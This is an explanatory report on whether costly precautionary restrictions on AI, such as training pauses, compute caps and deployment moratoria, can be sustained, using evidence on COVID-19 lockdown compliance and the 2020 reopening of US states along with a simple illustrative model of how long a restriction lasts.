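# Can costly precautionary restrictions on AI be sustained as their economic costs mount?

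## How costly restrictions weaken over time

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government or company imposes before the harm it guards against has fully occurred or is certain to occur. The COVID-19 lockdowns were precautionary restrictions. Since mid-2026, governments and companies have placed several on artificial intelligence (AI), and like the lockdowns, these cost money for as long as they last. Many pandemic restrictions weakened over time. It is unclear whether restrictions on AI would too, and which features help a restriction last.

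The question became practical in 2026. In June, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US government order, and OpenAI limited a new model to customers the government had approved (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

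Those steps run to weeks, while the people who think them too small are asking for years. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk from AI very low would take many years of slowdown. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contemplates a halt of decades, though it allows that five years might reduce the risk substantially, or might not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slowdown instead. But a slowdown also imposes economic costs every month, so the problem of sustaining it remains.

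*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), which draws on the US health insurance law of 2010, points out that analysts usually ask whether a policy is cost-effective and fair, and perhaps whether it could pass, but rarely whether it would last once enacted. This omission matters a good deal for an AI pause, because a strict limit that collapses after nine months could easily do less good than a mild one that holds.

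### Pauses, caps and moratoria

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time. Training starts with pretraining on huge quantities of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages need computing power, or compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, Gan (2026) uses "compute" to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. A laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, so giving more to one use leaves less for the other two.

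An AI pause is a halt to training more capable models, by one company, one country or many. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small, partial pause of two weeks in August, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release but continued smaller-scale training.

A compute cap limits the computing power that anyone may build, buy or use for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes as the standard case a treaty that caps the compute used to train a single AI. Even a cap below what developers commonly use wouldn't stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

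A deployment moratorium is a temporary ban on releasing or offering an existing model. The June order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had this effect. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling the model for all customers, and access returned on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

Amodei asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. The difference between pacing and a pause can be a matter of degree. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a limit on the size of new training runs could slow development if mild or stop it if strict.

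### Three routes of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a restriction's force over time. It happens by three routes, and each leaves different evidence.

Compliance decay means that people or firms obey an unchanged rule less as time passes. Behaviour can also change because the rules were relaxed, so a drop in staying at home does not by itself show decay. *A global analysis of the effectiveness of policy responses to COVID-19* reports that, on global average, its measure of staying at home fell from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent between 24 April 2020 and the end of 2021. Its index of how strict the rules were also fell, from about 80 per cent to 46 per cent, and much of the extra movement was movement that governments had allowed again.

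To tell whether adherence to a rule is weakening, researchers need to compare behaviour while the rule stays the same. The French modelling study *Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic* measured how mobility rose during France's second lockdown, while restrictions and recommendations were unchanged. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin, 2022) combined daily mobility data with the tier of restrictions in force in each Italian region. The French study also separates loss of adherence from differences in people's circumstances, since people in manual jobs and crowded households moved about more during restrictions anyway. Survey answers are a poor substitute for observed behaviour. In one survey that the French study cites, about 70 per cent of respondents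 approved of newly strengthened measures, yet almost half planned to break them.

The equivalent record for AI would be a list of the training runs a company started while its own rule remained unchanged. Outsiders can get that list only if the company allows it or a law or treaty gives inspectors access.

In formal loosening, the authority itself relaxes, postpones or repeals the rule. This is the easiest route to observe because it usually leaves a dated public document. Under a compute cap, as Finke notes, the authority can raise the limit, and a large enough increase amounts to ending the agreement. A record of formal loosening therefore needs to include the terms of each relaxation and what the authority originally promised, as well as the date.

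Evasion means that the restricted activity continues through loopholes, smuggling, relocation or substitutes. It should be measured by volume, such as how many banned chips reached a country or how much training moved to a place without the rule. Known cases give only a minimum, since smugglers hide their shipments. Substitutes are even harder to measure because they may be legal. The draft treaty on superintelligence raises the worry that AI able to automate much of AI research could speed up the search for more efficient algorithms, and that these could make up for restrictions on hardware. A cap could then become less effective even if every developer complied with it.

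One route can lead to another. A government that sees compliance falling may loosen the rule to save face, and one that enforces harder may push the activity abroad. When a company restricts itself, it both sets the rule and is bound by it. Management lifting a pause is formal loosening, while a research team quietly continuing a run that the pause covers is compliance decay. Outsiders could find it hard to tell the two apart.

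### Endings that are not erosion

Finke distinguishes between leaving an agreement to limit AI because its purpose has been achieved and wanting to leave before then. Only the second is erosion. Ending a restriction is justified when the danger has passed or when a better tool makes the blanket restriction unnecessary.

Some pandemic restrictions ended because governments tired of the cost, some because the risk had fallen, and some for both reasons. On 26 January 2022, during the Omicron wave, new cases worldwide reached a record 1,158 per million, while the ratio of deaths to cases was down to 0.19 per cent, according to *A global analysis of the effectiveness of policy responses to COVID-19*. Governments that relaxed their rules that winter were very likely tired of the cost, but they could also point to a real fall in the risk from each infection. In AI, better monitoring could reduce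 the need for broad restrictions, as vaccines did in the pandemic. OpenAI let some of its halted research resume in stages as each part came under new security controls, which appears to be a case of a better tool replacing a blunt one.

A fair test is whether the danger has fallen by the criteria the authority used when it imposed the rule. Often no such criteria exist. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. They deal mostly with a state that wants to leave early. Written criteria also create problems, because companies with money at stake would work to meet them whether or not the danger had fallen, and others might spend resources keeping the agreement in force after AI had become safe to develop.

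### An illustrative model

A simple calculation helps in thinking about how long a restriction might last. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

Let b be the benefit per month that decision-makers believe the restriction brings. Let c be its monthly cost at the start, weighted by politics: a loss that falls on people who can make trouble for the authority counts for more than the same loss falling on people who can't. The cost grows at a rate g per month, so after t months it is c × e^(gt). The restriction survives while the perceived benefit exceeds the cost. It ends when b = c × e^(gt), which gives

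t = ln(b/c) / g

If b = 10, c = 4 and g = 5 per cent a month, the benefit starts at 2.5 times the cost. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.92, and dividing that by 0.05 gives about 18 months until the two are equal.

Now suppose that compensation (payments, or income that the rule still permits) halves the cost, so that c = 2. The restriction then lasts about 32 months. The gain of roughly 14 months is the time that a cost growing at 5 per cent a month takes to double, so halving the cost again would add the same amount. Compensation of this kind delays the end of the restriction, but preventing it would require reducing the growth rate, g.

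If c is again 4 and the perceived benefit falls by 3 per cent a month while the cost rises as before, the two rates add up to a divisor of 0.08, and the restriction ends after about 11 months. The arithmetic is the same whether the benefit falls because the danger is shrinking or because people have stopped thinking about it. A shrinking danger would justify ending the restriction, whereas ending it through inattention would be erosion, and the date the restriction ended would not show which had happened.

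If a pause's benefit stays constant while its cost grows by 5 per cent a month, the benefit must start at about twenty times the cost to still exceed it after five years.

The weakest assumption is that the cost keeps growing, since much of political science would predict the opposite. *Quest for Durability* describes how new coalitions of interest groups, businesses and voters form around a policy after its adoption and protect it, and cites Herbert Kaufman's 1976 claim that all public policies eventually become immortal. But *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) argues that policies can also undermine their own support, for instance by imposing unexpected losses on organised interests. A precautionary restriction looks more likely than a pension to lose support this way because, unlike pensioners, the people it saves usually don't know they have benefited.

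Survey evidence from the pandemic partly supports the assumption. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites an experiment in Germany in which longer duration reduced acceptance of a lockdown the most, while how extensive it was mattered little. The same review cites US surveys in which support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November. A constant g doesn't describe that pattern well. If the cost levels off below the benefit, the restriction never reaches its end date.

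Growth in computing hardware is another reason to expect the costs of restricting AI to rise. In Gan's model, companies keep installing chips during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly broke the agreement would need to reach the frozen frontier. The other side would have less time to respond and would need more monitoring to feel safe. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows about 12 per cent a month. If the political cost of a pause rose that fast (Gan doesn't say that it would), the 18 months in the first example would shrink to about eight.

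The formula also treats a restriction as either in force or not, which leaves out two of the three routes by which restrictions weaken. Evasion can be included as a falling benefit, since a rule that people evade prevents less harm. Declining compliance reduces both the benefit and the cost, because people who ignore a rule no longer bear its cost. A rule that hardly anyone obeys may stay formally in force for years.

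### Features that could make a restriction last

The pandemic and AI cases can be compared on six features that bear on these quantities: who pays, whether the benefit is visible, the conditions for lifting the restrictions, compensation, enforcement, and rivals the restrictions don't cover.

Political resistance to a restriction depends partly on who bears its cost. A loss spread thinly over millions of people may provoke less resistance than a smaller one that falls on a few firms with lobbyists, though a lockdown that closes workplaces can impose large losses on many people at once. Support also depends on how visible the benefit is. Infections and deaths can be counted during an epidemic, whereas a catastrophe averted by a pause on AI training would leave nothing to count. Anthropic's delay in November is an extreme case, since Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted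 it.

An exit condition is a stated fact or date that ends or relaxes a restriction. It could make the cost easier to bear by limiting it, and it lets outsiders tell a justified ending from erosion. A fixed date is unambiguous, but Finke objects that developers who expect no renewal would spend the waiting time preparing for a burst of development, and that lobbyists could organise around the date.

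A laboratory could be compensated for a pause without government money, by selling some of the compute that the pause frees. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory at full speed uses half of its compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. A pause on capability research frees the first half, and the definition of a pause doesn't stop the laboratory from selling some of it. Under a deployment moratorium, by contrast, the developer has already paid for the training and can't sell the result.

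Enforcement covers who checks compliance and what happens to a violator. Finke assumes a pessimistic case in which no signatory can shut down another's AI development, and signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be enough for a while among states that want to keep trading with each other, but it seems a weak reason to keep following a rule whose cost grows every month.

A company that pauses while rivals not bound by the restriction continue loses ground to them, apart from any lost sales, and leads in AI are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

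## Compliance with distancing rules in 2020

Compliance decay is easiest to study when many people live under similar rules for a long time, as most of the world did in 2020. Researchers used repeated surveys, daily location data from mobile phones, and a University of Oxford database that scored how strict each country's rules were each day to estimate how far behaviour drifted while the rules stayed the same.

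The UK government acted on the expectation that compliance would fall well before anyone had measured a decline. In early March 2020 the Chief Medical Officer warned that if restrictions came too early, people would tire and the measures would be hard to sustain. The first lockdown followed on 23 March. *Pandemic fatigue?* (BMJ Opinion, 2021), by Stephen Reicher and John Drury, psychologists who sat on official advisory groups, describes how "behavioural fatigue" resurfaced in October 2020 as a reason to delay a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown that the government's scientific advisers wanted, and in December as a reason to relax the rules over Christmas. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, explained the Christmas decision by citing an assumption about how people would behave regardless of the rules. Expecting compliance to fall can therefore lead a government to formally loosen restrictions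 before any fall has happened.

Epidemic modellers, meanwhile, assumed in all the main models that people would follow the rules at a constant rate, according to *Flagging vs rising adherence*, an account by researchers who later measured the decline in compliance.

### Distancing fell while mask-wearing rose

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) made the broadest measurement of compliance in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They used 238,797 survey responses, gathered between April and late November 2020 in 14 countries (ten of them European), and Google location data from 124 countries up to 10 December. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how often in the past week they had avoided gatherings, avoided going out, or worn a mask. The researchers estimated how behaviour changed relative to the first 30 days after each country's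 first compulsory measure, holding the strictness of the rules constant.

Distancing fell in 2020, but the decline slowed and then partly reversed in the later months. A steady fall had been expected. Mask-wearing rose throughout the period.

| Behaviour | Change after 150–180 days | Change in the last period observed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
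| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The last period is days 210 to 240 for the survey answers and days 240 to 270 for the phone data. More visits to shops mean less distancing, so distancing changed in the same direction in all of the first four rows.

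Reported distancing fell by 15 per cent from its starting level, while the phone measures lost 44 to 46 per cent of the initial change in behaviour. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of a score on a five-point scale and the second is a share of a change in movement. The gap between them therefore does not by itself show that people told pollsters one thing and did another. In standard deviations, which measure a change against the usual spread of the data, the declines are similar, at 0.76 for the survey answers and 0.65 to 0.70 for the phone measures.

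US survey data show the same split, with larger swings. CIDRAP's *Fewer stayed home, more wore masks as pandemic wore on* describes a study in which Crane and colleagues surveyed a national panel of 7,705 people between April and November 2020. The share who stayed home except for exercise or essentials fell from 79.6 to 41.1 per cent, and the share who avoided eating in restaurants fell from 87.3 to 65.8 per cent. Mask-wearing rose from 39.2 to 88.6 per cent. An index of 16 protective behaviours, scored from 0 to 100, fell only from 70.0 to 60.1, but it understates the drop in the other behaviours because the rise in mask-wearing offset part of it. The index had already fallen to the high 50s by June, so nearly all of the decline came in the first two or three months.

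Petherick and colleagues attribute the split to how burdensome each measure is. Wearing a mask is a small burden, and people get used to it, as they did to seatbelts. Staying away from other people gets harder the longer it goes on, because missed visits and lost income add up and people don't get used to them. If that's right, whether a restriction lasts depends less on its initial burden than on whether that burden shrinks with practice or accumulates. The economic cost of halting AI training seems likely to accumulate.

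Mask-wearing may also have risen because early shortages eased, official advice became clearer, and wearing a mask became a social norm. But it didn't rise everywhere. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites surveys in five cities in Australia, the UK and the US that found adherence to mask rules falling along with adherence to other rules. *Adherence to COVID-19 preventive measures in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that in online surveys in six African countries, a combined score for masks, distancing and hygiene fell slightly, from 3.80 out of 5 in March to May 2020 to 3.57 in June to August. Most of the behaviours in that score are undemanding. On average, undemanding habits seem to last better than demanding ones, but they can still weaken over time.

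### Fatigue, lower risk and changed rules

People may leave home more often because they are tired of distancing, less afraid, short of money, or newly allowed out. A graph of their movements looks the same in each case, and the studies differ a lot in how much they did to distinguish these causes.

The effect of rule changes is the easiest to remove. Crane and colleagues' figures compare April with November, and US governors relaxed many of their orders in between, so some of the extra movement was legal. Petherick and colleagues controlled for this by including the strictness of eight kinds of rule, such as school closures and limits on gatherings, in their statistical model. Rules tended to loosen over time, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of time itself, so they also ran a stricter test. They first attributed as much of the behaviour as possible to the rules, including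 anything that time could have explained equally well, and found that the remainder still changed over time.

The French study *Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic* avoided the problem by comparing the first three weeks of a lockdown, in November 2020, with the fourth week of the same lockdown. This comparison needs far fewer assumptions, but it covers only a month.

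Perceived risk is harder to measure. The surveys Petherick and colleagues used didn't repeatedly ask people how dangerous they thought the virus was, so the team used three stand-ins: whether national deaths were rising, how often people searched Google for "COVID", and the temperature. Controlling for these reduced the estimated fall in reported distancing from 15 to 12 per cent, and the fall in the phone measures from about 45 to about 35 per cent. Changes in visible danger therefore account for roughly a fifth of the decline. They account for much more of the recovery, since the same controls reduced the share of lost reported distancing that was regained from 18 to 5 per cent. People seem to have relaxed for several reasons, and to have become more careful again mainly because the virus came back.

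People with chronic illnesses, who had more to fear, let their distancing slip less than healthy people did, and the gap widened over the months, which fits an explanation based on risk. Mask-wearing doesn't fit it, since it kept rising through a European summer when the danger seemed low. Proxies for risk such as national death figures probably also miss some of what people learned from experience, such as making repeated trips to the supermarket without getting infected.

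Enforcement could also matter, but there is almost no evidence about its effect. Petherick and colleagues had no data on fines or policing. They mention press reports that punishments became tougher in a few countries at about the time distancing recovered, but this is only suggestive. They also cite a German survey from the end of the first lockdown in which more people were willing to limit their contacts if the government asked them to than if it compelled them.

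Some researchers have looked for fatigue in health outcomes instead of behaviour, and this is riskier. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, studied 152 countries to the end of 2020. They counted a day as strict if the country scored at least 70 out of 100 on the Oxford index, and let the effect of tighter rules depend on T, the number of strict days a country had already been through:

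effect of tighter rules = β + γ × T

A negative β means that tighter rules reduce deaths, and a positive γ means that this reduction shrinks with each strict day. A simpler version without T estimates one average effect for the whole period. In that version, a rise of one standard deviation in strictness was associated with deaths about 75 per cent below the projected path roughly 60 days later. With T included, the effect on deaths was significantly weaker after 120 strict days than at the start.

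Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to fatigue in their paper's title, but their results leave room for doubt. If people had stopped obeying, tighter rules should have reduced movement less later in the year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference in the effect on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. However, a given cut in movement prevented fewer deaths later in the year than it had early on. The paper suggests that fatigue also weakened other precautions, such as mask-wearing, but this is hard to reconcile with survey evidence that mask-wearing was rising. The alternative it mentions, better treatment, testing and tracing, seems more likely. If so, lockdowns became less useful even though compliance fell little.

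### The case against fatigue

Some behavioural scientists rejected the idea of fatigue. In October 2020 Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey argued in BMJ Opinion's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* that UK surveys showed no continuing decline in compliance for fatigue to explain. In the largest survey, run by University College London, the share of people following most of the rules had stayed high since March. The share following all of them fell at first and then barely moved after July. The three scientists attributed part of that early fall to a sharp drop in trust in the government after it defended an adviser, Dominic Cummings, in late May, who many people believed had broken the lockdown.

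They also objected to the word "fatigue," which can mean feeling tired, being less able to do something because one's resources are depleted, or distress from a long unpleasant experience. None of these necessarily makes people break rules, and distress can just as easily make people resigned to them. The word also doesn't describe someone who opposes a lockdown because it will put them out of work.

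Reicher and Drury made the case again in January 2021, as England and Scotland went into another lockdown. They put adherence to distancing, hygiene and masks at 90 per cent or more, and cited polling in which 85 per cent of the public backed the new restrictions. They argued that people believed others were breaking the rules because the news covers house parties but not evenings spent at home. People who mistakenly think everyone else has stopped complying may then stop too. Their evidence is uneven in places. One of the two sources they cite for high adherence in the second lockdown, in November, is a preprint dated 3 April, months before that lockdown began.

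*Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) provides better evidence on the UK. It used the same University College London survey to follow 50,851 adults from April 2020 to February 2021, and grouped them by how their reported compliance changed. About a third reported high compliance throughout. Another 53 per cent, in two groups, complied less over the summer and then returned to roughly their earlier level in the second wave. Among the remaining 15 per cent, compliance fell sharply during the first lockdown and never fully recovered, though they still rated themselves at about five out of seven at the end. This last group tended to be younger, healthier and more willing to take risks.

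The sample wasn't random, and people who complied more were more likely to keep answering, so actual compliance was probably somewhat lower. Still, these results make it hard to believe that the British public as a whole gave up on the rules.

They also partly reconcile the two camps, who were often measuring different things. In the UK survey, people reported whether they were following the authorities' recommendations. Someone who went to a pub in August, when pubs were open, could truthfully say yes. Petherick and colleagues asked how often people avoided going out, and then corrected for the rules in force. A count of people who follow "most" of the rules also doesn't change when someone goes from following all of them to following most, whereas an average falls. Both camps can be right, because nearly everyone went on complying to a large extent, but less than before.

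### Money and the means to comply

The critics agreed that compliance with one rule, self-isolation, was very low. Only about 18 to 20 per cent of people in the UK who were supposed to isolate, because of symptoms or contact with a case, did so fully. Michie and colleagues pointed out that the figure had been about that low all along, so it couldn't be due to fatigue, which would have made compliance fall over time.

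To self-isolate, people need money, space and somebody to do the shopping. Reicher and Drury cite a survey from the first lockdown in which the most deprived people were six times more likely to leave home than the most affluent and three times less likely to isolate, although they were just as motivated. They also report adherence of up to 95 per cent in New York, where the city gave isolating people money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care. The comparison with the UK deserves some caution, because the New York figure rests partly on a personal communication from a member of the mayor's advisory committee and the two places differed in many other ways. But the gap between 18 per cent in the UK and 95 per cent in New York is so wide that the support could account for only part of it and still matter a lot.

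It is less clear whether lack of money also explains why distancing declined over time. If it did, distancing should have fallen most in poor countries and among unemployed people, but Petherick and colleagues found neither pattern. After 150 to 180 days, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and by 14.7 in low-income ones. Distancing changed over time in much the same way among unemployed people as among people with jobs.

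However, the poorest countries had less compliance to lose, because in the first month their visits to shops and leisure venues fell by 16.3 points less than those of rich countries. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Take me out* (Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2020) compared official lockdown rules with actual movement in 120 countries. Goldstein and colleagues, two of whom wrote the paper, summarise it as finding that the gap grew steadily, and grew faster where incomes were lower and fewer people had formal jobs. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 20,054 people in Spain. It found that the psychological impact of the restrictions was the best predictor of adherence in April 2020, but that the economic impact mattered more by September, which is what one would expect as savings run out.

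So compensation probably raises compliance, especially with rules that cost people their wages. The evidence that it slows the later decline is weaker, though the Spanish result suggests that support becomes more useful the longer a restriction lasts. If so, a government that pays people only for the first few weeks may be paying them when it helps least.

### Trust in other people

Trust in strangers stands out among the differences between countries. Petherick and colleagues divided 50 countries by how much people said they trusted others. Three to four months in, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by 3.7 percentage points more in the low-trust countries than in the high-trust ones. By six to seven months, the gap was 15.5 points. The high-trust countries had begun with weaker distancing but caught up because it declined more slowly there.

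Petherick and colleagues interpret this as a collective action problem. Staying at home does little good if everybody else goes out, so people will keep doing it only while they expect others to do the same. With 50 countries in the sample, the link could reflect something else that trusting societies share, although it remained after adjusting for income, inequality and trust in institutions.

Trust in institutions, however, made almost no difference to how fast distancing declined in their data. Confidence in government may help at first, when people rally behind it, and then wear off.

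### Measuring fatigue directly

All of this evidence relies on inferring tiredness from behaviour, which is what the critics objected to. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, instead asked people to rate six statements about their fatigue from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three concern information ("I am sick of hearing about COVID-19") and three concern behaviour, such as feeling strained by the rules. This definition of fatigue is narrower than the popular one because it includes people who are worn out by weeks of distancing but not those who ignore distancing because they doubt it works.

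The team used the scale in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and then fell until September 2021, though in Germany it plateaued before falling. The pattern was much the same after the team accounted for cases, deaths and the strictness of the rules. People with more fatigue reported following the recommendations less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated the loss of motivation that forms part of fatigue, which lowered participants' intention to comply.

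That's decent evidence that the feeling exists and makes people less inclined to comply. It's weaker evidence that the feeling drove the decline of 2020, because people don't always do what they intend. One of the statements is "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19", and agreeing with it is close to saying that you comply less, so some correlation with reported compliance is built in. The timing doesn't fit well either, since fatigue was rising in the autumn of 2020, when Petherick and colleagues saw distancing recover in Europe. Evidently people can be fed up and still become more careful if the danger is plain enough.

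People who trusted institutions reported much less fatigue, and trust was a far stronger predictor of fatigue than age, sex or employment. Yet trust in institutions hardly affected how fast a country's distancing declined. These findings don't strictly conflict, because one study compares individuals and the other compares countries. But distrust may make people resent a restriction sooner than it makes them break it, in which case a government looking only at compliance figures would miss the resentment.

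### The speed of decay

Estimates of how quickly compliance wears off differ by a factor of three or more. The fastest comes from *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* (Joshi and Musalem, 2021), which examined workplace visits in 93 countries during each country's first national stay-at-home order. In the median country, visits reached their lowest point 18 days into the order, about 50 percentage points below the average for the two weeks before it. Within the next four weeks, 30.1 per cent of that reduction had disappeared. Joshi and Musalem extended the trend and calculated that the whole reduction would disappear in about 112 days.

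Joshi and Musalem's method makes the decay look faster than it was. They measure from the lowest point of movement, after which it could only go up. They count a country as locked down for as long as either grade of compulsory general stay-at-home order was in force, so if a government moved to the milder grade or reopened offices, the extra movement would still look like fatigue. They didn't take case numbers into account. Employers also decide a good part of who goes to work, which is why Petherick and colleagues avoided workplace data. Joshi and Musalem did check whether governments might have ended lockdowns early where they weren't working, and found a similar pattern in long and short lockdowns.

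They also found that countries with deeper initial drops tended to have larger rebounds. This is weak evidence that people stop complying with harsh rules sooner, because the correlation is only 0.25 and some of it would appear by chance. A country with one unusually quiet week would show both a deep drop and a large rebound.

The figures from Petherick and colleagues imply a slower decline. A loss of about 45 per cent between the first month and the sixth is roughly 9 per cent of the original effect per month, or 7 per cent after allowing for visible risk. The decline was steeper at the beginning and had stopped by about the sixth month, so a straight line like the one behind the 112 days does not fit it. At its lowest, the distancing in the phone data beyond what the rules in force would predict was still a little over half its initial level.

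These rates allow a rough check on the March 2020 warning about fatigue. If a government had locked down two weeks sooner, its people would have been two weeks further into the decline in compliance on any later date. The lockdown would then have lost about 4 per cent of its initial effect at the slower rate, and about 15 per cent at Joshi and Musalem's rate. But Petherick and colleagues point to persuasive evidence that faster government action led to fewer deaths. Nobody had these numbers in March 2020, and worrying about fatigue was reasonable. But that worry justified waiting only if compliance would collapse within weeks, and even on the most pessimistic of these estimates it took months.

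## US states reopen in spring 2020

Compliance with distancing declined over months in 2020, but US governors began lifting their orders within weeks. In *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn* (2021), Adolph, Amano and colleagues tracked five kinds of distancing policy in each of the 50 states: stay-at-home orders, limits on gatherings, and closures of bars, restaurants and other businesses. On 16 April, 237 of a possible 250 policies were in force. Goolsbee and Syverson note in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) that only eight states never had a general lockdown.

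On 20 April, South Carolina became the first state to let people back into indoor businesses. By 4 May, 27 states had loosened their distancing rules, according to KFF's *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America*. Stay-at-home orders ended in five more states on 15 May, bringing the total to 23 by Ballotpedia's (2020) count. A few days later every state had begun to reopen, though more than a dozen still had stay-at-home orders, according to KFF Health News. By 6 July every state with a compulsory order had ended it in at least some counties.

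States formally loosened their restrictions while the virus was still spreading. Cases were rising again by mid-June, and Texas and Florida closed their bars for a second time that month.

### Georgia and the federal criteria

Georgia was the first state to reopen a wide range of businesses. On 20 April Brian Kemp, its Republican governor, announced that gyms, bowling alleys, barbers, nail salons, tattoo studios and massage therapists could open on 24 April, and restaurants and theatres on 27 April. Cities and counties could not set stricter or looser rules of their own (Georgia Governor's Office, *Gov. Kemp Updates Georgians on COVID-19*, 2020). The state's shelter-in-place order ran until 30 April, so Georgians were still under instructions to stay at home for about the first week of the reopening.

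Most of Kemp's reasons were economic. Crops were rotting, small businesses were failing, and hospitals that had postponed routine surgery were losing millions of dollars a day, which Kemp called "not sustainable long-term". Over five weeks, 1.1 million Georgians, about a fifth of the workforce, filed for unemployment benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Georgia businesses reopen cautiously amid coronavirus worry* (2020). The state's recorded COVID-19 deaths rose from 733 on the day of the announcement to 894 on the day the salons opened.

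Kemp also relied on guidelines that the White House had published on 16 April. They set out three phases of reopening and "gating" criteria for entering the first. A state was supposed to show a 14-day fall in new cases or in the share of tests coming back positive, and to have enough hospital capacity and testing. These exit conditions were weak because states could adapt them and nobody enforced them. Kemp said only that Georgia was "on track to meet" them. President Trump publicly objected that Georgia was moving too fast, but two administration officials told the Associated Press that he had repeatedly approved the plan in private.

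Few states met the criteria, though counts differed. Smith, Forster and Cassidy (2020), in *AP analysis*, found on 7 May that 17 states did not appear to meet the 14-day benchmark, and that many of these had begun to reopen anyway. The White House had never specified how to calculate the 14-day trend, and a state could pass by one method and fail by another, according to Fairmont Sentinel's *Governors disregarding White House guidelines* (2020). United States of Care's *Only Kentucky And North Dakota Meet White House Criteria For Reopening* counted just those two states. University of Maryland's *New Data Shows States Not Meeting Reopening Benchmarks* added criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization, for a total of six, and found that no state met them all.

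The criteria may even have sped up reopening, because after 16 April governors who wanted to reopen no longer had to argue against federal advice. They could cite a federal document on how to do it, and could usually find some indicator that was improving.

Exit conditions worked better where the authority that wrote them also controlled the stay-at-home order. On 14 May, New York extended its order by two weeks in the regions that had not met the state's criteria, including New York City. Five other regions had met them. But not every state wrote such criteria. The National Governors Association's *Summary of Public Health Criteria in Reopening Plans* (2020) lists none for Alaska, which began reopening the day Georgia's salons did.

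### The pressure on governors

National unemployment jumped from 4.4 per cent in March to 14.7 per cent in April. State governments were also losing sales and income tax revenue, and because nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, they couldn't borrow to cover a long closure as the federal government could. When Governor Brian Kemp announced Georgia's reopening, he warned of "tough conversations" about state spending.

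Protesters, some of them armed, gathered against the restrictions in several states with Democratic governors. Trump tweeted in support of the protesters on 17 April, a day after the White House published its criteria. But most of the public worried that states would ease too quickly. In polling that Adolph and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans had this worry in early April, compared with 87 and 47 per cent in May.

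Adolph and colleagues tested which of these pressures best explain the order in which states moved. For each policy still in force, they estimated how likely a state was to ease it on any given day between 16 April and 6 July, and how that likelihood varied with seven characteristics of the state. They then converted the results into days.

| Characteristic of the state | First easing came earlier by |
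|---|---|
| Low rather than high population density | 11.7 days |
| 0.81 rather than 5.29 recent deaths per million | 10.2 days |
| Republican rather than Democratic governor | 8.9 days |
| Black population of 14.2 rather than 3.5 per cent | 6.7 days |
| 2016 Trump vote of 55 rather than 39 per cent | 5.2 days |
| New cases trending down | 2.0 days |
| Share of positive tests trending down | 1.9 days |

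A Republican governor was 1.76 times as likely as a Democratic one to ease a given policy on a given day. Together, the two political characteristics made a difference of 14.5 days, about the same as the 14.1 days for the three health measures. The White House criteria centered on trends in cases and positive tests, which were the better guide to where the epidemic was heading, but these trends barely affected governors' decisions. Governors paid much more attention to deaths, which make the news but lag infections by weeks.

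An earlier study by the same team found that Republican governors imposed restrictions only two days later than Democratic governors. The parties therefore disagreed much more about when to lift restrictions than about whether to impose them. If that is typical, broad agreement at the start of a restriction is a poor guide to how long it will last.

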